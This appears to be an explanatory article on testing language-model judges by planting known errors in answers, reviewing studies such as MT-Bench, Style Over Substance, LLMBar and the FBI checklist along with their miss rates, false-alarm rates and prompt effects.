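# Testing language-model judges with planted errors

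## How a planted error tests a model judge

A model judge is a language model that grades the output of another language model. It reads a question and an answer and returns a score, a verdict or a preference, usually with a few sentences of explanation. Developers use model judges because most chatbot writing has no answer key. A short program can check a sum but not whether a travel blog post is engaging, and paying people to read thousands of posts is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of the practice, which it called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model).

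The judge makes mistakes too, so it needs checking. One way is to take a correct answer, put a known mistake into it, and see whether the judge gives the faulty version a lower score.

### Where the scores go

Leaderboards rank chatbots by judges' scores, and developers consult these rankings when deciding what to change. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, warn that the rankings may be fundamentally wrong if the judge is poor. Some companies also use a judge to decide whether a release can go ahead or to monitor a running product for lapses, according to *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026).

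Researchers also train models on the scores. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe in which a judge supplies the reward. The judge uses a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria, and decides whether the answer meets each one. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If the judge cannot detect a certain kind of mistake, training does nothing to discourage it.

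In best-of-N selection, a system writes N answers to a question and shows the user only the one with the highest score.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

The usual check on a judge compares its scores with human ratings. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The same paper contains a much smaller experiment on ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. In at least one case, it could solve the problem when asked separately but was misled by the answers it was judging. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the two results are compatible. A preference label records which answer a reader liked better but not why, so a judge can match most such labels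 while rarely catching arithmetic errors.

A good overall correlation can also hide a judge's weakness at comparing answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with reference labels. The correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept. Much of it came from differences between prompts, because some prompts drew weak answers from every model and both the judge and the labels scored those answers low. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27. When the judge picked the best of four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect picker would have made over a random one.

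The method of planting errors is older than model judges. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed from software testing to build CheckList, a set of behavioural tests for language models. One test adds "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline and checks that a sentiment-rating program doesn't score the tweet as more positive. Another swaps one city for another and checks that the rating stays the same. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, applied this approach to the automatic metrics that score machine-written text, such as BLEU, which counts overlapping words. They changed the director of *Titanic* from Cameron to Kate and compared the drop in the metric's score with the penalty that human readers thought fair.

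### The test, step by step

The tester starts with an answer that is sound but not necessarily flawless. Doddapaneni and colleagues took answers from GPT-4-Turbo and checked a random quarter of them by hand, since they cared only whether the score fell after the edit. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), who test judges on the work of research agents in *Time to REFLECT*, require only that the original not already contain the failure they plant, at the place where they plant it. Any other weakness appears in both versions, so it cannot explain a difference in their scores.

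The next step is to make a single edit that should lower the answer's quality, such as changing 1987 to 1887 or πr² to 2πr. People sometimes write these edits, but a language model more often writes them from a prompt. Wang, He and colleagues want each edit to be local, plausible and as small as possible, so that the judge cannot pick out the faulty version by its length, layout or style. The original and the faulty version then form a matched pair that differs only in the error.

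Someone has to check that each edit introduced the intended error. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes described an error correctly but failed to put it into the answer, so graduate students compared every edited answer with its original and decided whether it deserved a lower score. For *Time to REFLECT*, two annotators checked that the planted failure was present in the edited version and absent from the original, and that the edit had done no other serious damage. For code, a program can do this check. Mahmud (2026) ran every hardware module in *RTLReviewBench* in a simulator and kept a pair only if the sound module passed its test and the faulty one failed. Most of the faulty modules in that benchmark contain natural errors (mistakes that a model made unaided) rather than planted ones.

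The judge sees the answers only after this, without being told which is which, and the tester compares its output for the two versions.

### Three ways to ask for a judgement

Zheng and colleagues set out the three formats that nearly every later study uses.

In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score or a verdict. The tester runs the judge separately on the sound and faulty versions. Doddapaneni and colleagues count a miss when the score does not change. This format takes the least compute to run over many answers, though Zheng and colleagues expected it to overlook small differences.

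In pairwise comparison, the judge sees both versions together and picks the better one or declares a tie. Any verdict other than choosing the sound version counts as a miss. The order of the versions can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. The two versions in a matched pair are usually even more alike, so testers run each comparison in both orders. The format is also somewhat artificial, because a judge reviewing a single piece of work in real use has no sound version to compare it with.

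In reference-guided scoring, the judge sees a correct answer alongside the one it is scoring. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for factual questions, where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. In a planted-error test, the version without the error can serve as the reference. Doddapaneni and colleagues count a miss when the judge still gives the faulty version full marks. Many open-ended questions have no single correct answer to use as a reference.

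### Misses, false alarms and pairs

Three rates summarise the results.

Miss rate = faulty answers that the judge fails to penalise ÷ all faulty answers

False-alarm rate = sound answers that the judge rejects or marks down ÷ all sound answers

Pair accuracy = matched pairs in which the judge gets both versions right ÷ all matched pairs

A miss rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a judge that rejects everything misses nothing. When a judge gives scores instead of verdicts, testers measure false alarms with harmless edits, such as paraphrases, that should not change the score. Doddapaneni and colleagues included 516 of them. Some were intended errors that the human checkers thought deserved no penalty, and others were paraphrases by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. These edits showed that Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, when given a reference answer, was strict with sound and faulty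 answers alike. It gave full marks to between 1% and 5% of the faulty answers, depending on the type of task, which made it look like the strongest judge in the study, but it gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless edits.

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which a judge rejects the faulty version and accepts the sound one, so it is low for a judge that rejects too many sound modules. If the miss rate is *m* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, pair accuracy is at most the lower of 1 − *m* and 1 − *f*, and at least 1 − *m* − *f*. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the faulty modules and rejected 58.8% of the sound ones, and its pair accuracy was 40.4%. A judge that tossed a coin for each module would score about 25%, and one that rejected every module would score zero, though both would have an ordinary accuracy of 50%.

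### When both versions get the same score

Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 3, where 3 means fully correct, 2 means partly correct and 1 means poor. It gives a 2 to an answer about capacitors that is right but thin. The tester then changes "stores energy" to "generates energy". The judge mentions the mistake in its explanation but gives the answer a 2 again, because it rates the rest as useful and the whole answer as still partly correct.

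Most studies count an unchanged score as a miss, even if the judge noticed the error. In *Time to REFLECT*, the judge succeeds only if it scores the original strictly higher than the faulty version. To see how often a judge had noticed the error without changing its score, Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo read the explanations behind the unchanged scores and report any mistake they mentioned. Some did mention one, but a large share of the planted errors appeared in neither the score nor the explanation. Widening the scale from 1–3 to 1–5 helped slightly, so the coarse scale explains some of the misses, but probably not most.

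A wider scale does not guarantee finer marks either. Landesberg asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same prompt tied about two times in three. Side-by-side judgements tied on 3.9% of 7,000 pairs of answers, compared with 59.8% for separate scores on the same pairs. Where the separate scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the side-by-side judgement agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time. These answers had no planted errors, but the results show that a judge can often tell apart two answers to which it gives the same mark.

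Whether a tie should count as a miss depends on how the score is used. In best-of-N selection, a tie at the top means a random pick. In the training recipe that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model learns nothing from a group of answers with identical rewards. Counting ties as misses is fair for both uses. It is too harsh when a person reads the judge's explanation and would have found the error there.

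The rule also changes what counts as a bad result. The 50% of a coin flip is the right baseline for a detection rate only when the judge must name a winner and sees the pair once. Under the strict rule, a judge that gave each version a random mark from 1 to 3 would put the sound one ahead in three of the nine combinations, or 33%. On a 1-to-5 scale the figure is 40%. If a pairwise judge has to prefer the sound version in both orders, coin flips succeed 25% of the time. A judge that gives every answer a 3 has a detection rate of zero, though it never prefers a faulty answer to a sound one. A detection rate of 20% may therefore come from a judge that mostly gives ties, rather than one that chose the faulty version in the other 80% of cases.

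### How many of the alarms are real

Matched pairs contain as many faulty answers as sound ones. In real use, faulty answers are often a small minority, so a judge's rejection is less likely to be correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are faulty. Judge A misses 2% of the faulty answers and rejects 59% of the sound ones, while Judge B misses 25% and rejects 2%.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
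| Faulty answers caught, of 100 | 98 | 75 |
| Sound answers rejected, of 900 | 531 | 18 |
| Alarms in total | 629 | 93 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 16% | 81% |
| Faulty answers let through | 2 | 25 |

Judge A is realistic, since its rates are almost exactly those of GPT-4.1 on Mahmud's hardware code. Five of every six of its alarms are false, so anyone checking them will probably start to ignore them. The same judge would look far better on a test set of matched pairs, where 62% of its alarms would be real, but only because half the answers there are faulty. If a missed fault would be disastrous and a second check takes little effort, Judge A may still be the better choice, because only 2 of the 371 answers it accepts are faulty, compared with 25 of the 907 that Judge B accepts.

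The counts also mislead anyone who uses them to estimate how often the graded model fails. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives the relation. The share of answers a judge flags equals its false-alarm rate, plus the true share of faulty answers multiplied by the difference between its catch rate (one minus the miss rate) and its false-alarm rate. For Judge A, that is 0.59 + 0.10 × (0.98 − 0.59) = 0.629, so the raw count would put the failure rate at 63% when it is 10%. Judge B flags 9.3%, which is close to the true rate only because its 25 misses and 18 false alarms nearly cancel out. It would still flag 20 of the 1,000 answers if none were faulty.

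## False but well-written answers: the first tests, 2023 and early 2024

A judge that gives one verdict on overall quality has to weigh correctness against length, detail and good English. Two experiments from 2023 measured how judges weigh these qualities. In the first, researchers deliberately had flaws written into answers. In the second, researchers mostly collected existing answers that look good but do not do what the user asked.

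### Twelve kinds of answer

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, used 40 questions that need no special expertise, such as how best to deal with stress. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a correct answer and three answers with factual errors (one minor error, about three minor errors, about three major ones). It also wrote two answers in imperfect English, one with an advanced learner's spelling mistakes and one with an intermediate learner's grammar mistakes. It wrote each answer at about 100 words and again at about 50, which makes twelve types. GPT-4 sometimes left out the intended flaw, so Wu and Aji read every answer and edited the ones that needed it.

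The minor errors are mostly invented names and wrong numbers. One answer about stress recommends ten hours of sleep and a meditation teacher called John Zen. The version with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The judges compared answers in pairs and could declare a tie. Comparing every type of answer with every other, in both orders, took 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-1 and a pool of 377 paid crowd workers judged all of them. Twenty experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200.

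Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Every answer type starts at 1000 points and gains or loses points with each comparison. If one type is *d* points ahead of another, it should win a share of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. A 100-point lead means an expected share of 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%.

| Answer type | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
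|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, but about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

All four groups ranked the correct answer first but disagreed about the order of the rest. GPT-4 rated answers with several major falsehoods 90 points above true answers in poor grammar, which means it should prefer the false ones about 63% of the time. The experts rated the true answers 216 points above the false ones. The instructions asked the judges to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, but did not list grammar, so GPT-4 was penalizing bad grammar without being asked to.

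The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that answers with factual errors are rated higher than answers that are too short or ungrammatical. For length, the ratings only partly support this. GPT-4 preferred an answer with several minor errors to a correct answer of half the length, but it rated an answer with several major errors 235 points below that short answer. In some comparisons, though, it mentioned the major errors in its explanation and still chose the longer, false answer.

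The crowd workers barely distinguished between the types. Their ratings imply that a correct answer would beat one with several major errors only 59% of the time, so their votes would be a poor test of a judge's fact-checking. The experts ranked the types more sensibly, but their ratings come from only about 33 comparisons for each type, so the smaller gaps between them may be noise.

These are planted errors, but the answers are not matched pairs. GPT-4 wrote each version from scratch, and the stress answers have little in common beyond the question. The experiment therefore shows how judges rank one kind of flaw against another, but not whether a judge would notice a single wrong number in an otherwise identical answer.

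Wu and Aji then asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language in three separate queries. On accuracy, GPT-4 now ranked the full-length answers by how bad their errors were: 1200 for correct answers, 1120 for one minor error, 993 for several minor errors, and 794 for major ones. Correct answers with bad grammar scored 1018, well above the answers with major errors. But GPT-4 still did not fully separate accuracy from language. Bad grammar lowered a correct answer's accuracy score by 182 points, and on language GPT-4 gave the answers with major errors 995 points against 1415 for the correct ones, though the answers with errors were supposed to be in good English. Separate questions did not help the crowd workers, who rated short correct answers at 963 on accuracy and short answers with major errors at 955.

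### LLMBar: answers to the wrong question

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the right verdict is not a matter of taste. It has 419 instructions, each with two answers, only one of which follows the instruction. The judge has to pick that answer.

A hundred of the pairs form the "natural" set, which comes from existing collections of human preferences. Zeng and colleagues checked these by hand and discarded or rewrote any pair without an objective winner. In one discarded pair, the instruction was to write a yes-or-no question, and "Did you have lunch today?" was labeled better than "Did you attend the meeting?"

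The other 319 pairs are the "adversarial" set, in which the bad answer usually looks better than the good one. Zeng and colleagues produced the bad answers in four ways. For the largest subset, Neighbor, they searched the same dataset for a similar but different instruction and used its answer. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4, and the good answer is "96". The bad answer, taken from a question about how to calculate the surface area of a cube, clearly explains the formula 6s² but never gives a number. For GPTInst, GPT-4 altered the instruction and ChatGPT answered the altered version, so a question about "smaller fish to fry" is paired with a fluent account of "bigger fish to fry". For GPTOut, they asked GPT-4 to write an answer that seems right but is unhelpful. They wrote the last subset, Manual, themselves.

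Only GPTOut and Manual come close to planting an error, and even there nobody edits a sound answer to make the faulty one. When asked for subtly bad answers, GPT-4 mostly produced answers that were either correct or obviously wrong. One answer that was kept responds to "Make up a nickname for me" with "Sure, your new nickname is 'Nickname'."

Zeng and colleagues then had four judges based on ChatGPT compare each candidate pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked and corrected the remaining pairs by hand. In the cube example, they changed the good answer from 144 to 96.

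LLMBar filtered its adversarial set to keep cases that were hard for ChatGPT, so a judge's error rate on the set is a poor measure of how often it errs on ordinary answers. The filter also partly explains any low score for ChatGPT itself.

### What the judges of 2023 scored

To see whether people could agree on the right answers, Zeng and colleagues gave each of 80 pairs from the dataset to two team members who had not built it. The two agreed on 94% of pairs overall and on 57 of the 60 adversarial ones. Agreement between two people is not quite the same as accuracy against the label, but this result suggests that few of the pairs are debatable.

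The models judged each pair in both orders, and their accuracy is the average over the two. Random guessing would score 50%. With a plain prompt, every model scored between 76% and 93.5% on the natural set. On the adversarial set, GPT-4 scored 73.1%, Google's PaLM 2 60.7%, Falcon-180B 47.6%, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat 32.6% and ChatGPT 32.0%. The last two picked the wrong answer about two times in three because they tended to pick the better-looking one. Falcon scored near 50% because its verdicts often depended on the order of the answers. When it had to reason before deciding, it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 12% of pairs, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50% when the two orders are averaged.

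On three older test sets built from human preferences, weak and strong judges had looked much alike. LLMBar separated them.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to improve the prompt. The simplest change was to add a few general rules, including that the judge should put following the instruction ahead of helpfulness and detail, and that an answer should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for. In further versions, the judge first wrote either up to three questions specific to the task (for "Give three tips for staying healthy", the first was whether the answer gives exactly three tips) or its own answer as a reference. GPT-4's accuracy, in per cent, changed as follows.

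| Subset | Pairs | Plain prompt | With rules | With rules, questions and reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | 93.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Neighbor | 134 | 64.2 | 78.7 | 85.4 |
| GPTInst | 92 | 76.6 | 86.4 | 89.7 |
| GPTOut | 47 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 72.3 |
| Manual | 46 | 75.0 | 80.4 | 83.7 |
| Average of the four adversarial subsets | 319 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 82.8 |

Most of the gain came from the rules, which add a few lines to the prompt and need no extra calls to the model. The rules describe what is wrong with most of LLMBar's bad answers, so they may help less with other kinds of error. The gain was largest on Neighbor, where the bad answer belongs to a different question. On GPTOut, where the bad answer is a deliberately poor response to the right question, the full prompt did slightly worse than the plain one, but the difference is only about two of the 47 pairs.

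Asking GPT-4 to reason before giving its verdict lowered its adversarial score from 80.8% with rules alone to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often showed a stronger bias towards the more polished answer.

Writing its own reference answer mattered most in a side experiment where GPT-4 had to choose between a right and a wrong sum for two-digit additions in base 9. With rules alone, it chose the right sum 21.3% of the time, far below chance, most likely because it was adding in base 10. When it first wrote its own questions and answer, it chose correctly 93.5% of the time. This fits the maths test by Zheng and colleagues, in which wrong answers misled GPT-4.

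Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-4 score each answer separately from 0 to 9. With a plain prompt, it was 74.0% accurate on the adversarial set, almost the same as in side-by-side comparison. But it gave both answers the same score in 23% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half right. If ties counted as wrong, its accuracy would fall to about 62%. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also gives half credit for ties on LLMBar. Scores from different papers can be compared only if we know how each one treated ties.

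### Newer judges on the same pairs

The GPT-4 scores here are from the June 2023 version and are now out of date. Researchers still use LLMBar, often to test smaller models that they can train or run themselves.

In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) trained judges from two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, first on about 100,000 judged pairs of answers, then on 31,340 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. After the first stage, the larger judge scored 55.0% on LLMBar's adversarial subsets. Ordinary preference training on the votes raised that to only 57.1%. A likely reason is that votes record which answer people liked, and LLMBar's bad answers were chosen to be easy to like.

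Their own method did much better. It uses the model's internal activations to estimate how likely each verdict is to be right, then decides from that estimate which mistakes to correct most strongly and which examples to show the model again. The larger judge reached 70.2% with this method and the smaller one 65.0%, both below the 73.1% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with a plain prompt.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested a panel of five open models, including OLMo 3, Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model judged all 419 pairs, answering with a single letter. The panel's majority vote was wrong on 37.1% of pairs. GPT-4, an older but stronger judge, had an error rate of about 24% with a plain prompt in 2023, when its scores on each subset are weighted by size.

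The same study compared three wordings of the rubric. Under the standard wording, the judge should choose the better or correct answer. Under the strict wording, an answer with any material factual or instruction-following error should lose. Under the evidence-first wording, the judge should check factual support and compliance with the instruction before choosing, without writing the check down. For example, if the instruction is to generate an eight-character password and one answer has ten characters while the other has eight, the strict wording makes explicit that the ten-character answer must lose.

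Ba and colleagues combined the three rubrics with both answer orders to measure how much the verdict probabilities changed, not to find the best wording. They considered a verdict less trustworthy if it depended on phrasing or position. The 37.1% error rate is for the standard wording in the original order, so we can't tell from it whether the strict wording would have led to fewer errors.

They gave each verdict a risk score that combined this sensitivity with two other signals. These were the panel's overall uncertainty and any mismatch between a judge's confidence and the confidence predicted from the rest of the panel. On LLMBar, the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores were still wrong 23.8% of the time, though this was a clear improvement on 37.1%. The score was least useful where the panel was most confident. When the judges' average probability for one answer was 80% or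 more, a wrong verdict got a higher risk score than a right one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

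## The FBI checklist: 2,400 edited answers and five judges

The 2023 experiments don't show which kinds of mistake a judge overlooks. Wu and Aji's faulty answers differ from the correct ones in almost every sentence, and many of LLMBar's bad answers respond to a different instruction. Doddapaneni and colleagues edited one answer in one way at a time, sorted the edits into 22 kinds, and counted how many of each kind a judge missed. They named the benchmark FBI, from "find blind spots" and "interpretable checklist". Their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award in November 2024 at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing.

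### Questions, answers and edits

The researchers collected 1,809 English prompts from six existing test sets, including LLMBar and Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench, and sorted them by hand according to the ability a good answer needs. Some require long-form writing, such as advice on managing time, and others require facts, such as what a capacitor does. Instruction-following prompts include explicit conditions, such as a four-line poem containing the words "peace", "sky", "race" and "ground". Reasoning prompts include the old puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball.

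The researchers sampled 100 prompts for each ability, took extra maths problems from two other collections, and wrote 200 instruction-following prompts themselves because too few existing ones suited the errors they wanted to plant. The paper gives the total as 500, slightly less than the sum of these numbers. GPT-4-Turbo answered the prompts and then edited its answers, following separate instructions for each kind of error.

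Six kinds of edit damage the writing. GPT-4-Turbo introduced grammar mistakes ("This is good" became "This are good") or spelling mistakes ("toxicity" became "tocixity"), made the tone or terminology inconsistent, disrupted the chronological or logical order, made the text incoherent, or made it vague and lacking in context. An edit to the order of a time-management plan might put the weekly review before the planning.

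Another six kinds of edit affect facts. They swap a fact for a related but wrong one (electricity for magnetism), swap a name (Poland for London), change a number (1987 to 1887), negate a statement ("will have" to "wont have"), add a false fact, or remove a fact the answer needs. For example, the capacitor answer might lose the statement that a capacitor stores energy.

Five kinds of edits break the prompt's instructions. The edited answer does less than the prompt asked, does more, ignores the format, ignores a required order, or makes a wrong assumption about the request. If the prompt asked for a four-line poem, the edited answer might have three lines or add an unrequested commentary.

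The last five introduce reasoning errors. GPT-4-Turbo added a calculation error (2 + 3 = 6), miscopied a number from the question, used the wrong units, used the wrong formula (2πr for πr²), or kept the correct working and changed only the final answer. For example, the working for the bat-and-ball puzzle might reach 5 cents while the last line gives 10.

The seventeen graduate students who checked the edits labelled each one valid, invalid, harmless, irrelevant to its category, or unclear. If the intended error was missing from the answer, they added it by hand. The paper does not report how often two students agreed, which matters most for kinds of error where a penalty is debatable, such as a single misspelled word.

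Of the 2,400 edited answers, 516 have harmless edits and the other 1,884 have planted errors: 528 in writing, 483 in facts, 379 in instruction following and 494 in reasoning.

### Eleven prompts and three definitions of a miss

GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers using eleven prompts that the researchers adapted from earlier studies. In five of them, it scores a single answer. The simplest of these requires only a score, and the next also requires an explanation. The other three add a rubric, an "axis", or both. An axis is one quality for the judge to focus on, chosen to suit the question, such as whether the answer to a factual question contains invented content.

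The five pairwise prompts follow the same pattern but replace the rubric with general rules for comparing answers. The last prompt gives the judge the original answer as a reference and asks for a score out of ten for the edited one.

The table gives the percentage of errors that GPT-4-Turbo missed under each prompt. The last column gives the percentage of harmless edits that did not change its score or verdict, so higher is better there.

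| Format | Prompt | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Score only | 73 | 67 | 71 | 22 | 83 |
| Single answer | Score and explanation | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 71 |
| Single answer | With rubric | 85 | 73 | 80 | 33 | 96 |
| Single answer | With axis | 83 | 74 | 75 | 38 | 96 |
| Single answer | With axis and rubric | 86 | 76 | 77 | 37 | 97 |
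| Pairwise | Verdict only | 73 | 52 | 83 | 36 | 93 |
| Pairwise | Verdict and explanation | 77 | 46 | 67 | 35 | 74 |
| Pairwise | With rules | 75 | 63 | 68 | 41 | 74 |
| Pairwise | With axis | 64 | 44 | 59 | 27 | 71 |
| Pairwise | With axis and rules | 64 | 42 | 61 | 32 | 72 |
| Reference | Score and explanation | 26 | 11 | 49 | 4 | 63 |

(The paper's summary prints 43% for reasoning with an axis, but its own counts, 186 misses among 494 errors, give 38%.)

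The miss rates in a column aren't directly comparable, because the definition of a miss depends on how the judge is used. As defined in the first section, a judge scoring a single answer misses an error if its score doesn't change, a judge comparing a pair misses if it fails to choose the original in both orders, and a judge with a reference answer misses if it gives full marks. The apparent drop of half or more with a reference may therefore come partly from the change in definition.

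The test with a reference is the easiest to pass because any score below ten counts as a catch. On the writing questions, GPT-4-Turbo gave 26% of the faulty answers ten out of ten and another 41% nine. If a catch required eight or less, the miss rates would be 66% for writing, 33% for facts, 65% for instructions and 11% for reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo also marked down 37% of the harmless edits. The reference clearly helped with facts and reasoning, where the judge marked down 89% and 96% of the faulty answers. For instruction following, it marked down 51%, not far above the rate for harmless edits.

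Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that even the best models and prompts missed more than half of the errors on average. If the four abilities count equally, their figures support this for seven of the eleven prompts. Of the other four, plain scoring with an explanation missed 48%, the two pairwise prompts with an axis missed 49% and 50%, and the reference prompt missed 23%. Without a reference, GPT-4-Turbo therefore missed about half of the errors with a well-chosen prompt and up to nearly 70% with a badly chosen one.

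### Why the rubric made things worse

Adding a rubric to single-answer scoring raised the miss rate for every ability. The rate rose from 57% to 85% for writing and from 54% to 73% for facts. A rubric is the usual remedy for a judge that marks too loosely, so this result is a problem for anyone who builds judges. Doddapaneni and colleagues suggest that extra criteria may make a judge more thorough overall without helping it detect subtle errors.

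The harmless edits suggest a different explanation. GPT-4-Turbo's score changed for 29% of them with the plain prompt and for only 4% with the rubric. The rubric made the score steadier whether or not the answer contained an error. To allow for this, we can subtract the share of harmless edits that moved the score from the share of errors that the judge caught. For facts, this gives 46 − 29 = 17 points with the plain prompt and 27 − 4 = 23 with the rubric. The corresponding results are 46 and 63 points for reasoning, 14 and 16 for instructions, and 14 and 11 for writing. The comparison is crude because the paper gives one figure for all the harmless edits, not one for each ability. Still, some of the plain prompt's apparent catches probably came from an unstable score.

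This means that "rubrics hurt" is true of the miss rate but doubtful as a statement about how well the judge tells good answers from bad. The rubric is still unsuitable for some uses, because a judge that gives the same mark to 85% of flawed and flawless essays is no help in choosing between them.

The rubrics used a scale from 1 to 3, which leaves little room to deduct for one wrong date. Widening it to 1 to 5 lowered the miss rates slightly. Two other results also suggest that the scale was a minor cause of the misses. GPT-4-Turbo still missed about half of the errors in pairwise comparisons, which use no scale. And if the judge had detected the errors but lacked a score to reflect them, its explanations would have mentioned them, yet with the rubric only 10% of the missed errors came with an explanation that mentioned any mistake.

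In pairwise comparison, adding an axis to the prompt did help, lowering the miss rate from 77% to 64% for writing, from 67% to 59% for instructions, and from 35% to 27% for reasoning. Rules alone left the miss rates for writing and instructions almost unchanged and raised the miss rate for facts from 46% to 63%. Adding rules to the axis made almost no difference. However, the judges rated only 72% of the harmless edits as equal to the original when given an axis and rules, compared with 93% with the verdict-only prompt.

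GPT-4-Turbo rarely preferred a faulty answer. The paper reports its verdicts on 1,826 of the 1,884 errors when it was given an axis and rules. The judge chose the original in both orders for 915 errors, called the two answers equally good for 382, gave inconsistent verdicts when the order changed for 458, and chose the faulty answer in both orders for 71. In a product that shows users whichever of two answers the judge prefers, a tie or an inconsistent verdict means the faulty one appears roughly half the time, so the practical damage is smaller than a 50% miss rate suggests.

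### Which errors got through

The averages hide large differences between kinds of edit. The table shows GPT-4-Turbo's miss rates, in per cent, for three prompts: plain scoring with an explanation, pairwise comparison with an axis and rules, and scoring with a reference.

| Kind of edit | Errors | Single answer | Pairwise | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing** | | | | |
| Grammar | 92 | 57 | 64 | 11 |
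| Spelling | 100 | 80 | 93 | 14 |
| Inconsistent tone or terms | 84 | 58 | 81 | 37 |
| Muddled order | 71 | 75 | 97 | 66 |
| Incoherence | 91 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Vagueness or lack of context | 90 | 67 | 47 | 36 |
| **Facts** | | | | |
| Related but wrong fact | 94 | 51 | 39 | 1 |
| Wrong name | 87 | 51 | 28 | 9 |
| Added false fact | 68 | 56 | 36 | 3 |
| Wrong number | 74 | 59 | 40 | 8 |
| Negated fact | 91 | 46 | 27 | 0 |
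| Missing fact | 69 | 64 | 87 | 52 |
| **Instructions** | | | | |
| Does less than asked | 100 | 43 | 41 | 32 |
| Does more than asked | 50 | 38 | 30 | 44 |
| Ignores format | 99 | 58 | 48 | 43 |
| Ignores required order | 49 | 59 | 98 | 80 |
| Wrong assumption | 81 | 85 | 98 | 62 |
| **Reasoning** | | | | |
| Calculation error | 149 | 23 | 27 | 4 |
| Miscopied number | 83 | 14 | 24 | 5 |
| Wrong final answer only | 97 | 44 | 34 | 1 |
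| Wrong units | 77 | 21 | 48 | 13 |
| Wrong formula | 88 | 22 | 33 | 1 |

GPT-4-Turbo rarely missed contradictions when it had the original answer as a reference. It gave full marks to none of the 91 answers with a negated fact and to one of the 94 with a related but wrong fact. It did much worse with missing facts and shuffled steps. Every sentence in those answers can be true, so a judge that checks statements one at a time will find no error. An editor or a teacher would probably notice a recipe with the baking step before the mixing step, but GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to 66% of the answers with steps out of order.

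In the pairwise test, GPT-4-Turbo consistently preferred the faulty answer in 65 of the 81 cases where the edit added a wrong assumption, but in only six cases across the other 21 kinds of edit combined. An added assumption makes an answer longer, and the judge may have taken the longer answer to be more helpful. The students may also have been stricter about unstated assumptions than most users would be.

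The miss rates for spelling are surprising given Wu and Aji's experiment, in which GPT-4 rated correct answers with spelling mistakes far below clean ones. The two studies used different models and answers, so the results don't contradict each other. Ignoring a typo is also reasonable for a judge that checks medical advice, though not for one that grades essays.

### Errors the judge wrote down and did not penalise

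GPT-3.5-Turbo searched the explanations behind the unchanged scores for any mention of a mistake (see the first section). Some of the mentions it found may be about something other than the planted error.

With the plain prompt, the judge's explanation mentioned a mistake in 140 of the 904 missed errors (about 15%). Counting those as catches would lower the miss rate from 57% to 51% for writing and from 25% to 18% for reasoning.

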